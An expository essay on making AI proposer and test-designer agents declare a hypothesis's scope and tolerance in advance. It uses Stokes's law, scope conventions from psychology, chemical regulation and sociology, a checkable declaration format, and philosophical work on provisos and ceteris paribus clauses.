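# Declaring the scope of an AI-generated hypothesis and ruling out tests that fall outside it

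## Hypotheses, their scope, and the separate roles of proposer and test designer

A scientific hypothesis is a testable claim about how some part of the world behaves. Every hypothesis has a limited scope, which is the set of cases it covers. For example, a hypothesis about how a gene works in one kind of tissue does not cover other tissues, and a formula for slow flow does not cover fast flow. A failure outside the scope does not refute the hypothesis.

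Human scientists mostly settle scope informally. Because they share a training, they know roughly what a colleague meant, and they would dismiss an attempt to refute a formula for slow flow with a test on fast flow. Automated systems have less shared background to rely on. Machines have formed and tested hypotheses for some time. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) recounts how the robot scientist Adam chose and ran experiments on yeast genes to decide between competing hypotheses. Newer systems use agents, programs in which a large language model plans steps and calls tools, and they often split the work. One agent, the proposer, puts forward hypotheses, and another, the test designer, chooses tests meant to defeat them. If the test designer earns a reward for each defeat, somebody has to decide which defeats count, and that decision needs a scope that the proposer wrote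 down before anyone knew the results.

### From a sentence to a scoped claim

Huang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications*, built POPPER, a system in which language-model agents test hypotheses written in ordinary English. They define a hypothesis as a statement that a relationship holds between a set of variables in a context. In their example, "Gene VAV1 regulates IL2 production in immune tissue", the variables are the gene VAV1 and the production of IL2 (interleukin-2, a protein immune cells use for signalling), the relationship is "regulates", and the context is immune tissue. An experiment that found no link between the two variables in liver cells would not count against this hypothesis, because it only covers immune tissue.

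People often leave the context out of a hypothesis. The gene hypotheses on which Huang and colleagues tried POPPER follow the template "Gene A regulates Phenotype B", which has no slot for a tissue. One states that the gene ZAP70 regulates the production of interleukin-2. POPPER's design agent proposed checking whether the activity of ZAP70 rises and falls with that of interleukin-2-related genes across tissues. The test returned a p-value of 0.0088, and POPPER counted the result as evidence. Because the hypothesis doesn't specify a tissue, we can't tell from it whether the test was fair. If it included "in immune tissue", most of the tissues in a body-wide dataset would fall outside its scope.

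For hypotheses that predict a quantity, a sharper form is available:

for every case x in scope S, |y(x) − f(x)| ≤ ε

Here x is a full description of one case, f(x) is the predicted outcome, y(x) is the measured outcome, and ε is the tolerance, the largest error the hypothesis allows inside its scope. S corresponds to the context in the three-part definition, and f corresponds to the variables and the relationship. The tolerance has no counterpart in that definition. To refute a claim of this form, a test designer needs a single case in S whose outcome differs from f(x) by more than ε. An error outside S does not refute the claim, however large it is. The same f with a different S is therefore a different hypothesis, which can be tested by different experiments.

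Stokes's law, for example, gives the drag on a sphere moving slowly through a fluid as F = 6πμrv, where μ is the fluid's viscosity, r the sphere's radius and v its speed. The formula works very well for a steel ball a couple of millimetres across sinking through glycerine, which is very viscous. For the same ball in water, it gives a sinking speed more than ten times the real one. The ball moves quickly in water, and most of the drag then comes from the fluid's inertia, which the formula leaves out. The law does hold in water for a fine enough grain of silt, because the grain settles slowly. Whether the law holds therefore depends on size, speed, density and viscosity together.

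Nobody regards water as having refuted Stokes's law, but somebody who had only the formula, with no S attached, would have to. King lists this among the things that a future AI scientist must be able to do: recognise that an equation is an approximation, work out the conditions under which it applies, and know which neglected terms matter outside that regime. (A regime is a range of conditions in which the same effects dominate.)

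### Why the proposer should not be its own tester

A proposer cannot show that its hypothesis is correct when proposing it, because the hypothesis concerns something not yet known. According to the survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a language model or a person instead rates the idea for novelty and plausibility. The rater judges the idea without testing it empirically, so a fluent model can get a high rating for a false hypothesis.

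Fa and Culjak (2026), in *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, want a "falsification-first standard", under which agents look mainly for ways a claim can fail. They support this with a small demonstration in which two agents received the same data from a US national health survey. One was told to find evidence that people with more vitamin D in their blood have fewer symptoms of depression, and the other to find no correlation. Both had to make defensible choices, but they could vary the weighting, the adjustments, the construction of the outcome and the restrictions on the sample. Both succeeded. The first found that each extra 10 nmol/L of vitamin D was associated with a score 0.045 points lower on a depression questionnaire (p = 0.0006), and the second found essentially no association (p = 0.855).

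The two agents reached opposite headline conclusions, but their results are less opposed than they look. On the same scale, the first agent's estimate is −0.0045 points per nmol/L, and the second agent's confidence interval runs from −0.0050 to +0.0060, so the second analysis does not exclude the first one's effect. The reversal is still worrying, and one of the choices open to the agents, how to restrict the sample, is a choice of scope made while looking at the data.

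Fa and Culjak propose that the agent that produces an analysis should also attack it. King argues instead that a reliable architecture should "separate generation from acceptance". In this design, generators produce varied candidates, and independent modules check them for consistency, derive predictions, look for decisive experiments and reject any candidate that no experiment could distinguish from its rivals.

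The best evidence for separating the proposer from the test designer comes from programming, where a program plays the part of the hypothesis and a test is an input with an expected output. In *Code-A1*, Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026) report that a model that writes both the program and the tests will write trivial tests for its own program if it can see the code. The usual precaution is to hide the program, but then the tests are generic. Wang and colleagues instead trained two models, rewarding one for passing tests and the other for exposing defects, and let the tester read the code. Hiding the code from the tester lowered the program-writer's score on one benchmark from 72.69 to 68.66. But the two-model setup scored only modestly higher on average than a single model that did both jobs without seeing the code when writing tests (56.95 against 55.88 for the smallest model, and 70.72 against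 70.39 for the largest).

A proposer and a test designer can have separate prompts without being separately trained. In *Beyond Self-Critique*, Eze (2026) had one model play an Advocate, a Skeptic and an Arbitrator over 40 research hypotheses. With opposed instructions, the system marked 22.0% of claims as contested, against 15.4% when the debaters shared the same prompt structure. But a single model criticising in one pass reached 20.1%, so opposed instructions gained little over self-critique. Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026) give a reason to expect this in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, where they argue that critics that re-rank candidates only reorder what the base model has already produced. The same worry applies to tests, because if a proposer has not considered inertia, a test designer running on the same model may well miss it too.

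### What a designer does when defeats pay

Giving the proposer and the test designer opposed rewards creates its own problem, because it encourages the designer to test hypotheses outside their scope. Suppose the proposer offers Stokes's law, which applies to slow flow, and the designer earns a point for every failed prediction. The designer could look for a subtle failure within slow flow, such as a ball sinking close to the wall of a narrow tube, where the wall adds drag. Or it could drop the ball in water, where the ball sinks too fast for the law to apply. The water test takes no ingenuity and the prediction fails every time, so training that rewards failed predictions will lead the designer to choose it.

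Researchers faced this problem before language models were involved. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, trained an agent to navigate mazes laid out by a second program, the adversary. An adversary that is rewarded whenever the agent fails has an incentive to wall off the goal. They therefore added a third player that attempts the same maze, and set the adversary's reward to that player's score minus the agent's. In an impossible maze both score the same, so the adversary gets no reward.

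Language models that set tasks drift the same way. Huang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Skill Self-Play*, start with a reward that is highest when the solver succeeds half the time and zero when no one can solve the task. They report that this reward alone still often leads to ill-posed or unsolvable tasks, so they give no reward for a task that fails a validity check. *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025) describes an agent that plants bugs in software. Its reward rises as fewer solvers repair a bug, but it is penalized if none can.

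Wang and colleagues tested training without such a safeguard. They scored their test-writing models on a combination of how often the tests were correct and how many planted faults they caught. When the training reward weighted validity and difficulty equally, the smallest model scored 7.14. With no weight on validity, training became unstable and the score was 3.94, below the 4.35 from supervised training alone. Rewarding only validity also failed, because the model converged on trivial tests.

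These remedies deal with impossible or malformed tests, but not with tests that are feasible but unfair. Applied to Stokes's law, the maze remedy would reward the test designer whenever a rival formula succeeds where the proposer's fails. The water test would then earn the full reward, because formulas that include inertia handle water well. Anyone can do that experiment in a kitchen, but it falls outside the cases Stokes's law is about. Programming tasks usually come with a reference solution or a stated limit on inputs that settles what is legal. A new hypothesis about nature comes with neither, so tests of it have to be checked against its declared scope.

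### Two ways to get admission wrong

A test is admissible if failing it would count against the hypothesis as declared. Admitting a test from outside the scope can make a true hypothesis look false. For example, Stokes's law describes drag in slow flow, so a ball falling quickly through water is not a fair test of it. Excluding a test that is within scope can also let a false hypothesis survive. Suppose a proposer wrongly claims that drag in slow flow grows with the square of the ball's radius. Timing balls of different sizes as they fall slowly through glycerine would expose the mistake, but a ruling that large balls "do not really count" would hide it.

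Programming contests offer a close parallel, because each problem states which inputs are allowed. *CodeHacker* (2026) describes an agent that searches for inputs that make contestants' programs fail, and a validator that rejects illegal inputs. Before using the validator, the agent tests it with illegal inputs to see whether it is too loose, and then with legal inputs to see whether it is too strict.

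How much bad tests cost depends on how common they are, and for programs there is a formula. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Two-Stage Reinforcement Learning for Sound and Adversarial Test Generation in Code LLMs*, consider choosing among N candidate programs by taking the one that passes the most of K tests. Let α be the chance that a random test wrongly fails a correct program. Let δ be the chance that a test passes the correct program and fails a given wrong one, taking the wrong program that is hardest to catch. If the tests are independent and δ is larger than α, the chance of choosing a wrong program is at most

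(N − 1) · exp(−K(δ − α)² / 2)

With 16 candidates, 400 tests and δ = 0.3, the bound is about half a percent when α = 0.1. When α = 0.2, it is above 1 and guarantees nothing. Xu and colleagues assume that every input is legal, so their bad tests have wrong expected answers rather than out-of-scope inputs. A correct program fails either kind of test, so the same lesson applies to out-of-scope tests. When unfair tests are nearly as common as revealing ones, adding more tests helps only slowly.

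The first error, wrongly admitting a test, can favor a hypothesis as well as count against it. POPPER tries to reject a null hypothesis, the claim that the relationship is absent, and treats each rejection as support for the hypothesis of interest. A positive result from an irrelevant test can therefore count as support for a false hypothesis, which is why Huang and colleagues check relevance before running experiments. The second error, wrongly excluding a test, is harder to notice in any design because the test never runs and so leaves no result that anyone could dispute later.

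### The arbiter

The proposer benefits when tests are ruled out of scope, and the test designer benefits when they are ruled in, so neither should make that decision. An arbiter, which can be a person, program or model, should decide whether a test counts. The arbiter receives the scope declaration (the written statement of scope) and a description of the proposed test, and decides whether the case lies in S and whether a miss larger than ε would count against the hypothesis. The arbiter does not judge whether the hypothesis is true, likely or interesting.

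Existing systems include parts of this role under various names. In *AdverMCTS* (2026), an attacker earns rewards for tests on which candidate programs disagree. An arbiter checks that the tests are valid, a job close to this role. The Arbitrator in Eze's system instead weighs the arguments and marks each claim as supported, contested, refuted or unknown. In *FALCA* (2026), a Falsifier agent attacks a candidate answer to a search question but may not choose the final answer. Its instructions require it to distinguish a hard contradiction from missing evidence.

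Timing matters as much as independence. An arbiter who already knows that the ball sank too slowly will find it hard to rule impartially on whether water is within scope. *ULTRADISCOVERY* (2026), which adapts POPPER's approach for an exploring agent, notes that POPPER screens each proposed test before it runs, and the same order suits rulings on scope. The declaration must come even earlier. Bisht and colleagues recommend a central preregistration repository for all AI-generated hypotheses, which would record each hypothesis before its test. If the record included S and ε, neither side could adjust them afterwards.

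Ruling on a test in advance will not settle every dispute. King asks that AI scientists learn to tell a failed theory from a failed experiment, and an admissible test can still be carried out under the wrong conditions. If the glycerine has absorbed water from the air, its viscosity is lower than the label says, and the test that was run is not the one the arbiter approved. That question can only come up after the result. Before the test, the arbiter accepts the declared scope however narrow it is, so a proposer that declares a very narrow scope is safe from nearly every test.

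## What a scope declaration has to contain

A scope declaration should let an arbiter decide whether any proposed test falls within the scope before anyone runs it. "Slow flow" is too vague, because the proposer and the test designer can disagree about how slow the flow must be. A usable declaration specifies the kind of system, the ranges of the variables, the measurement and procedure, the tolerance, the time and place, and the reason the boundary lies where it does.

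### The six fields

A scope declaration has to name the kind of system its variables describe. Stokes's law, for example, is about rigid spheres. A round air bubble rising through a very clean liquid is outside its scope, because the air inside the bubble circulates and the drag is about a third lower than the law predicts. In a study of people, the kind of system is a population. Simons, Shoda and Lindsay (2017), in *Constraints on Generality (COG)*, propose that every empirical paper in psychology name the population its findings apply to. This population is usually wider than the group the researchers recruited. The participants may all come from one university's subject pool, while the researchers believe the finding holds for all adults. If they declare all adults, they accept any sample of adults as a fair test.

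A separate range for each variable is often not enough. Whether Stokes's law holds depends on size, density and viscosity together, so the declaration has to limit their combination, not just the diameter. Even with ranges, the declaration also has to state the kind of system. The OECD's *(Q)SAR Assessment Framework* (2023), which guides regulators on models that predict a chemical's properties from its structure, gives the example of a model built for certain classes of organic chemicals. Regulators should set aside the model's predictions for other classes, even if the substance's physical and chemical properties fall within the declared ranges.

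The measurement and procedure need a separate field because two methods of measuring "the same" quantity can give different numbers. For this reason, the first of the OECD's (2004) five principles for such chemical models requires a definition of the predicted property, including the experimental system behind it. Stokes's law needs the viscosity at the temperature of the run. Glycerine loses about 8% of its viscosity for each degree of warming near room temperature, so a careless thermometer reading can look like a failure of the law. In psychology the procedure can include the experimenter. Lindsay had earlier co-written a study in which an interviewer's suggestions led students to "remember" a childhood prank that never happened. One author, a skilled interviewer, ran every interview. In the statement they drafted for that study, Simons and colleagues say that the interviewer's skill probably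 raised the rate of false memories.

A number alone does not define the tolerance, which is the ε in the formula for a scoped claim. "Within 5%" could mean 5% of the predicted value or of the measured value, and it could apply to every case or only to the average. A single case outside the tolerance refutes a claim about every case, but not necessarily a claim about the average.

The obvious way to declare time and place is to give a date and a country. Simons and colleagues note that a study of attitudes to same-sex marriage might have different results in the 1990s and in 2017. Sociologists have another approach, illustrated in Martha Foschi's encyclopedia article *Expectation States Theory*. The theory concerns how members of a small group judge one another's competence, and some of its predictions are about gender. Instead of listing the societies in which those predictions hold, the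 theorists require that the person in question treats gender as a sign of competence. This condition can be met in any century or country, and people within one society can differ in whether they meet it. However, researchers must then establish that the participants meet it. *On Scope Conditions* (Foschi, 1997) examines how an experiment's design can satisfy such conditions and how researchers can check that it did.

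The last field, the reason for the boundary, lets others judge whether the boundary is in the right place. Simons and colleagues accept two grounds for expecting a finding to generalise, direct evidence and predictions from theory, and they want readers to treat a purely theoretical extension as not yet supported. A boundary can likewise come from theory or from the limits of the evidence. A proposer might stop at a certain speed because inertia becomes too large there, or because nobody has taken measurements beyond it. If the reason is inertia, a test designer knows what to look for near the boundary. If it is a lack of measurements, the hypothesis may well hold at higher speeds, and the next experiment should probably test it there.

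### From a tolerance to a boundary

When the reason is a known effect that the formula leaves out, such as inertia in Stokes's law, the proposer can calculate the boundary. The Reynolds number compares the fluid's inertia with its viscosity:

Re = ρvd/μ

Here ρ is the fluid's density, v the ball's speed, d its diameter and μ the viscosity. In 1910 the physicist Carl Oseen worked out the first correction for inertia. Written with the diameter instead of the radius, the corrected drag is

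F ≈ 3πμdv · (1 + (3/16)Re)

The part in front of the bracket is Stokes's law, so the law's error is about (3/16)Re. If the proposer allows a 5% error, (3/16)Re can be at most 0.05, so Re can be at most about 0.27. A 1% tolerance would lower that limit to about 0.05. Stokes's law therefore has no single speed at which it stops working, and a boundary means little unless the tolerance is stated with it.

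Oseen's correction is an approximation. Near Re = 0.27 it slightly overstates the extra drag, so the limit is a little lower than it needs to be. At much higher Re it is too inaccurate to use, so this method would not give a reliable limit for a tolerance of, say, 50%.

The limit on Re has a more serious defect: Re depends on the speed, which is what the experiment measures. Suppose the law predicts a speed that corresponds to Re = 0.20, and the ball sinks 50% faster, missing the prediction by ten times the tolerance. If the arbiter calculates Re from the measured speed, the result is 0.30, which is above the limit, so the failure is ruled out of scope. A limit on the measured Re therefore discards some failures in which the ball sinks too fast but keeps those in which it sinks too slowly.

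The remedy is to replace the measured speed with quantities known beforehand. A ball sinking at a steady speed has a drag equal to its weight minus its buoyancy:

3πμdv = (π/6)d³(ρs − ρ)g

where ρs is the density of the ball and g the acceleration due to gravity. Solving for the speed gives v = gd²(ρs − ρ)/(18μ). Putting this into the Reynolds number gives

Re = gd³ρ(ρs − ρ)/(18μ²) = Ar/18

Ar, the Archimedes number, is gd³ρ(ρs − ρ)/μ². It contains only properties of the ball and the fluid, plus gravity. The limit Re ≤ 0.27 becomes Ar ≤ 4.8. (Using Oseen's drag in the balance instead of Stokes's would move the limit to about 5.0, so 4.8 is again slightly cautious.)

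For a 2 mm steel ball, Ar is about 0.33 in glycerine at 20 °C and about 530,000 in water. The limit of 4.8 allows steel balls up to about 4.9 mm across in glycerine, but in water it allows quartz spheres only up to about 0.067 mm, roughly the size of the coarsest silt.

A limit on Ar excludes only tests in which inertia matters. A tube of width D increases the drag on a ball of width d by a fraction of about 2.1d/D, as long as the tube is much wider than the ball. In a tube ten times as wide as the ball, the increase is about 21%, however small Ar is. If the declaration does not mention the tube, a test in that tube is in scope and the hypothesis fails it. The declaration needs a separate limit for each neglected effect that could cause an error as large as the tolerance.

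### Silence outside the scope and predicted failure

A limit of Ar ≤ 4.8 doesn't specify what the proposer expects above it. The proposer may be making no claim there, in which case no result above the limit counts for or against the hypothesis. Or the proposer may be predicting that the formula fails there, which is a further claim that a test designer can try to refute by finding a case above the limit where the formula works.

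*Expectation States Theory* predicts that a man working with a woman on a task will expect to do better than she does if he treats gender as a sign of competence and has no information about whether men or women are generally better at the task. If he does not treat gender that way, the theory makes no prediction, so it does not imply that he will expect them to do equally well. He might still expect to do better for some other reason, and that would not count against the theory.

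The difference mattered when later studies dropped another of the theory's conditions, that group members are ready to accept a partner's ideas if these help solve the task. Status still affected what people in these studies expected of each other. Because the theory had made no prediction about such groups, this result was a reason to widen its scope. If the theorists had predicted that the effect would disappear without this condition, the same result would have refuted that prediction.

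Making no claim about where a formula fails is the safer default for a proposer, and usually the more honest one, because evidence that a formula works in one place is seldom evidence that it fails in another. Stokes's law is an exception because there is evidence of where it fails. At Ar = 25, balls sink about 13% more slowly than the law predicts, and the gap grows as Ar increases. A proposer could therefore declare that the law holds within a 10% tolerance up to Ar = 4.8 and overestimates the speed by more than that tolerance above Ar = 25, and make no claim about the range in between. The water test, which was unfair as a test of the law itself, is a fair test of the claim about Ar above 25.

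### Theories that state their own limits

Physicists call a theory "effective" when its limits are part of its design. Galileo's rule that falling bodies accelerate at a constant rate is an early example. According to Newton's theory of gravity, the Earth's pull at a height h is weaker than at the surface by a fraction of about 2h/R, where R is the Earth's radius, about 6,370 km. With a 1% tolerance, and ignoring air resistance, Galileo's rule therefore holds up to about 32 km. As with Oseen's correction, the boundary is where the error, calculated from a more accurate theory, reaches the tolerance.

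The proposer of a new hypothesis usually has no more accurate theory to consult, but the limits of some theories can be calculated from the theories themselves. In the 1930s Enrico Fermi described radioactive beta decay as four particles interacting at a single point. The reaction rates in this theory grow with energy, and at a few hundred GeV (one GeV is roughly the energy equivalent of a proton's mass) they imply probabilities greater than one. The theory therefore has to fail by that energy, whatever replaces it. It becomes inaccurate at much lower energies because a particle called the W boson, with a mass of about 80 GeV, carries the force. The error grows roughly as the square of the ratio of the energy to 80 GeV, and is about 1% at 8 GeV.

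A contradiction inside a theory therefore gives only an outer limit on its scope, and the real scope may be much smaller. A proposer who has neither a better theory nor an internal limit can still declare the range over which the formula has been checked, and give the extent of that checking as the reason for the boundary.

### Formats already in use

Several fields already require authors to state something like a scope. The table gives an example of each format and shows how it treats conditions the author did not mention.

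| Format | Example of an entry | Conditions not mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| Scope conditions in sociology | The person values the task, wants to do it well and will accept a partner's ideas if they help | Should make no difference |
| Constraints on Generality statement | Bridge players from near-novice to expert, in their regular game, who do not know what other players predicted | The authors know of no reason why they would matter |
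| Applicability domain of a chemical model | Alcohols and ketones with molecular weights from 50 to 300 (invented for illustration) | Regulators consider them separately when judging reliability |
| Context field in DiscoveryBench | "men younger than 20" | The hypothesis covers the whole dataset |

Wikitheoria, a website where sociologists build theories out of small modules, requires every module to include scope conditions. Its sample module, written to illustrate common mistakes, is about how ideas spread and "applies in cultures that have mass media and electronic communication networks". The module also limits its scope in a definition, which describes innovation as something that happens "in post-industrial societies". A reader who checked only the scope conditions would miss this second limit. Someone who writes a declaration should search the definitions for such limits and move them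 into the scope.

Constraints on Generality statements cover the participants, materials, procedure and historical moment. In one example, bridge players overestimated how well they would do in the next session, although they accurately remembered their past scores. Simons and colleagues expect this result to extend to other games in which people regularly play the same opponents, but perhaps only to games that mix skill and luck. They recommend ending each statement with a standard sentence to the effect that the authors have no reason to think anything else matters. FORRT's glossary entry *Constraints on Generality (COG)* sets a stronger default, which is that readers assume unlisted conditions are irrelevant to whether the finding replicates.

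A scope declaration should settle in advance what counts as a repetition of the study. *Constraints on generality statements are needed to define direct replication* (2018) points out that this often cannot be decided afterwards, because differences in procedure can be interpreted in more than one way. But Simons and colleagues let authors leave out whatever almost any reader would take for granted, such as that participants in a hearing experiment can hear. That rule works among psychologists but is a poor one for a test designer that is rewarded for every failure, because the designer has an incentive to exploit whatever is left unstated.

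Chemical regulation has the closest equivalent to a scoped claim with a tolerance. The OECD's 2023 framework defines a model's applicability domain as the range of chemical structures and responses in which it "makes predictions with a given reliability". When software automatically decides whether a substance is inside the domain, others should be able to verify the decision independently. Under the framework, predictions for doubtful cases, such as substances near the boundary, may be more uncertain, but they go on to a separate assessment of reliability instead of being rejected at once.

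The domain also has legal consequences. The EU provision reproduced in REACH Online's *Qualitative or Quantitative structure-activity relationship ((Q)SAR)* allows a model's result to replace a test only if the substance falls within the model's domain and other conditions are met. The framework notes that a narrower domain generally improves a model's performance. A reader who sees only the accuracy figure therefore cannot tell how much of it comes from leaving out difficult chemicals. *Scope*, a chapter on research methods in social science, describes the same tension between generality and fit to the data.

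*DiscoveryBench* (2024) is a set of tasks in which an AI agent has to produce a hypothesis from data and a question. Like POPPER, it uses a three-part form consisting of a context, variables and a relationship. It defines contexts as "boundary conditions that limit the scope of a hypothesis". In the example from the table, the full claim is that a product's popularity is proportional to age among men younger than 20. *Agentics 2.0* (2026) still uses this form.

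When DiscoveryBench scores an answer, a language model first judges whether the context in the agent's answer is equivalent to the one in the reference answer. If it is not, that part of the answer gets no marks for its variables or relationship. A relationship that is too broad but includes the right one gets half marks, but a context gets no partial credit. DiscoveryBench therefore penalises an agent that makes the scope too broad or too narrow, but it can do so only because it has a reference answer, which a new hypothesis lacks. Its form for stating a hypothesis also lacks a tolerance and a procedure. If the context is left out by mistake, the claim covers all the data, which allows the test designer a wider range of tests.

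DiscoveryBench adapted its form from *On the scope of scientific hypotheses* (Thompson and Skau, 2023), where "scope" has a different meaning. In Thompson and Skau's sense, "x and y have a positive linear relationship with a slope of 0.5" has a narrower scope than "x and y are related". If the narrow claim is true, the broad one is too, so narrowing the scope in this sense makes a hypothesis easier to refute. Limiting the cases a hypothesis covers, which Thompson and Skau call setting "boundary conditions", makes it harder to refute. If Stokes's law holds in all liquids, it also holds in glycerine, so the claim about glycerine alone is harder to refute. An AI agent told to "narrow the scope" of its hypothesis could therefore make it easier or harder to refute, depending on which meaning it follows.

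### What discovery agents write down

Many discovery agents have no field for scope. *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration* (Yu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) presents EpiCompass, which helps an agent keep track of its hypotheses and the evidence for each. The paper defines a hypothesis as a mapping from experiments to outcomes, so each hypothesis makes a prediction for every experiment the agent could run. In one of the test environments, an experiment consists of two masses and a distance, the outcome is the force between the masses, and the agent has to find a hidden, altered law of gravity. The definition suits such an environment because the hidden law generates every outcome.

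It suits approximations such as Stokes's law less well, because the ball in water would count against them. EpiCompass can also label a result "neutral", meaning that it has no bearing on the hypothesis. This label is the closest EpiCompass comes to a scope, but EpiCompass assigns it only after the outcome is known.

Other agents write a falsification condition beside each prediction, stating in advance which result would refute it. This is an improvement, but it doesn't replace a scope declaration. For example, "A ball that sinks 10% too slowly would refute this" sets the tolerance but leaves open whether the ball may be in water. The arbiter needs both the falsification condition, which fixes ε in the scoped claim, and the scope declaration, which fixes S.

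### A declaration that a program can check

The declaration below covers the sinking speed of a ball under Stokes's law. D is the inner width of the container.

```
claim:       speed = g·d²·(ρs − ρ) / (18·μ)
tolerance:   measured speed within 10% of predicted speed,
             in every run
system:      one rigid, smooth sphere [yes/no]
             still liquid [yes/no]
             viscosity independent of shear rate [yes/no]
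ranges:      g·d³·ρ·(ρs − ρ) / μ² ≤ 4.8
             D ≥ 100·d
             ρs ≥ 1.5·ρ
             predicted speed ≥ 1 mm/s
procedure:   d known to 0.5%
             μ known to 1% at the temperature of the run
             both densities known to 0.1%
             timing accurate to 0.5%, and done at least
             100·d from the surface and from the bottom
time/place:  any date, any place; use the local value of g
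reasons:     Ar limit: inertia adds up to 5% to the drag
             D limit: walls add about 2%
             density limit: errors in ρs − ρ stay small
             speed limit: faint currents disturb slower balls
outside:     silent, with one exception:
             if Ar ≥ 25 and all other conditions hold,
             measured speed is more than 10% below predicted
```

The tolerance is 10% instead of 5% because inertia can account for about half of it, and the walls, the ends of the container and measurement error can account for most of the rest. A 5% tolerance with the limit Ar ≤ 4.8 would leave room only for the error from inertia, so a careful experiment near the limit could refute a law that was as accurate as expected.

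Every numerical condition depends on quantities known before the ball is released, including the speed the formula predicts. A 2 mm steel ball in a jar of glycerine 25 cm wide passes the range checks, with an Ar of 0.33 and a predicted speed of about 10 mm/s. In a tube 2 cm wide, the same ball fails the check on D. In a wide tank of water, it fails the check on Ar but falls under the exception. If it sank there as fast as Stokes's law predicts, the result would refute the proposer's claim about Ar above 25.

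The program cannot check whether the sphere is rigid or the liquid is still. It relies on the yes-or-no entries, which somebody who has looked at the apparatus has to fill in before the run.

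## Ceteris paribus clauses and the charge that they are empty

The declaration for Stokes's law does not mention magnets. A strong magnet under the jar makes a steel ball sink faster than the law predicts, even though the setup passes every check on size, density, viscosity and container width. The proposer could add "no magnets", but the test designer could then put the jar in a centrifuge. Scientists usually cover whatever they have not listed with a ceteris paribus clause, a phrase such as "other things being equal" or "if nothing interferes". Such a clause would let the proposer exclude the magnet, but it might also let them exclude any test at all, and some philosophers have concluded that a claim with an open clause has no content.

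### Hempel's magnets

Even a simple prediction depends on unstated conditions. In *Provisoes*, the philosopher of science Carl Hempel (1988) gave the example of a metal bar that we infer is a magnet because iron filings cling to it. According to the theory of magnetism, if the bar breaks in two, both pieces are magnets, and their poles attract or repel each other. So if the pieces hang close together at the same height on long thin threads, they should turn until they lie in a straight line.

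Every step can fail even if the theory is correct. The bar may be lead with glue on it. If the bar breaks at a high temperature, the pieces may lose their magnetism. A strong outside magnetic field could turn the pieces parallel to each other, and a draught could blow them out of line.

Hempel used the word "proviso" for the assumption, usually unstated, that only the factors already taken into account affect the outcome in a particular application of a theory. A prediction needs this assumption, but the theory of magnetism, for example, cannot guarantee it, because the theory has no bearing on whether there is a draught in a particular room. Making the prediction merely probable does not help, because the theory also has no bearing on how often draughts occur.

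A short proviso can exclude many kinds of interference. To predict the motion of a double star from gravity alone, an astronomer has to assume that no electric, magnetic or frictional forces are at work, and no "telekinetic, angelic, or diabolic influences". Newton's second law is about the total force on a body, so the astronomer can exclude all of these at once by assuming that the total force on each star equals the other star's gravitational pull. The declaration for Stokes's law could exclude the magnet in the same way, by requiring that only weight, buoyancy and drag act on the ball. Someone would still have to establish that this was true of a particular jar.

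When a prediction fails, scientists sometimes blame an unmet proviso, and Hempel describes two cases. In the 1840s, Uranus was not moving as Newton's theory predicted. Astronomers conjectured that an unknown planet was pulling on it, and the discovery of Neptune confirmed this. In the second case, Robert Millikan measured the electric charges on oil drops and concluded that they were all whole multiples of one smallest charge. Felix Ehrenhaft did similar experiments and found smaller charges. Millikan suggested that dust had settled on Ehrenhaft's drops, that the drops had evaporated, or that the battery had run down. Ehrenhaft worked hard to remove such disturbances and still got the smaller charges.

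Nobody ever fully explained Ehrenhaft's results. Physicists gradually disregarded them because other laboratories could not generally reproduce them and because Millikan's value worked in different applications. Millikan had also left deviant measurements of his own out of his publications, sometimes without even guessing at the cause. He turned out to be right about the charge, but someone proposing a false hypothesis could discard results in the same way.

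Hempel held that scientists cannot make a general policy of blaming failures on unspecified disturbances, because a theory protected in this way would predict nothing. He thought that in ordinary periods of science they look only for kinds of disturbance that accepted theories describe. A physicist may suspect friction but not telekinesis, because no accepted theory describes how telekinesis acts, so nobody could check whether it was present.

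### Kinds of clause

Hempel did not think it helpful to call provisos ceteris paribus clauses. "What other things, and equal to what?" he asked. Earman and Roberts (1999), in *Ceteris Paribus, There Is No Problem of Provisos*, distinguish the two more sharply. A proviso is a condition for applying a theory to a case, whereas a ceteris paribus clause is part of a claim that would be false without it. *Hempel's Provisos and Ceteris Paribus Clauses* disputes this separation and treats the difficulties as a single cluster. An arbiter would probably still want to keep them apart. If a draught disturbs the two magnets, somebody can shut the window and repeat the test, but repeating the test more carefully achieves nothing when the case lies outside the hypothesis's scope.

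The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ceteris Paribus Laws* (2011) distinguishes comparative from exclusive clauses, a distinction it credits to Gerhard Schurz. A comparative clause requires other factors to stay the same. "Other things being equal, more alcohol in a driver's blood makes an accident more likely" compares two situations that differ in alcohol but not in the weather or the road. The driver's reactions may differ, because alcohol affects them. An exclusive clause requires interfering factors to be absent. "Other things being equal, planets have elliptical orbits" holds only if no appreciable force besides the sun's gravity acts on the planet, and keeping another force constant would not be enough.

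Experimenters can test a comparative claim without listing the other factors. They divide a sample at random, change the factor of interest in one group only, and compare the groups. Apart from chance differences, random division balances all the other factors, including those nobody has thought of. But the change itself can introduce another factor, as when a new teaching method gets better results than the old one just because the novelty motivates the teachers. Many comparative claims also contain an exclusive clause. The claim about alcohol, for example, assumes a driver in a normal psychological state.

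Exclusive clauses can be definite or indefinite. A definite clause specifies what must be absent. Lange (1993), in *Natural Laws and the Problem of Provisos*, discusses the law that a heated metal bar lengthens in proportion to the rise in temperature. The law fails if somebody is hammering on the ends of the bar, but excluding all hammering would go too far, because soft hammering merely makes the bar slide if it rests on a nearly frictionless surface. Earman, Roberts and Smith (2002), in *Ceteris Paribus Lost*, reply that physicists can state the condition briefly by requiring that no external stresses act on the bar's boundary. They call a clause "lazy" if its author could have spelled it out and didn't bother.

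In "Birds can fly, other things being equal", the clause "other things being equal" is indefinite. A bird may have a broken wing, oil on its feathers or a parasite, and no finite list covers every possibility. Strevens (2012), in *Ceteris Paribus Hedges*, mentions writers who think that an exact statement of such a regularity would have to be infinitely long.

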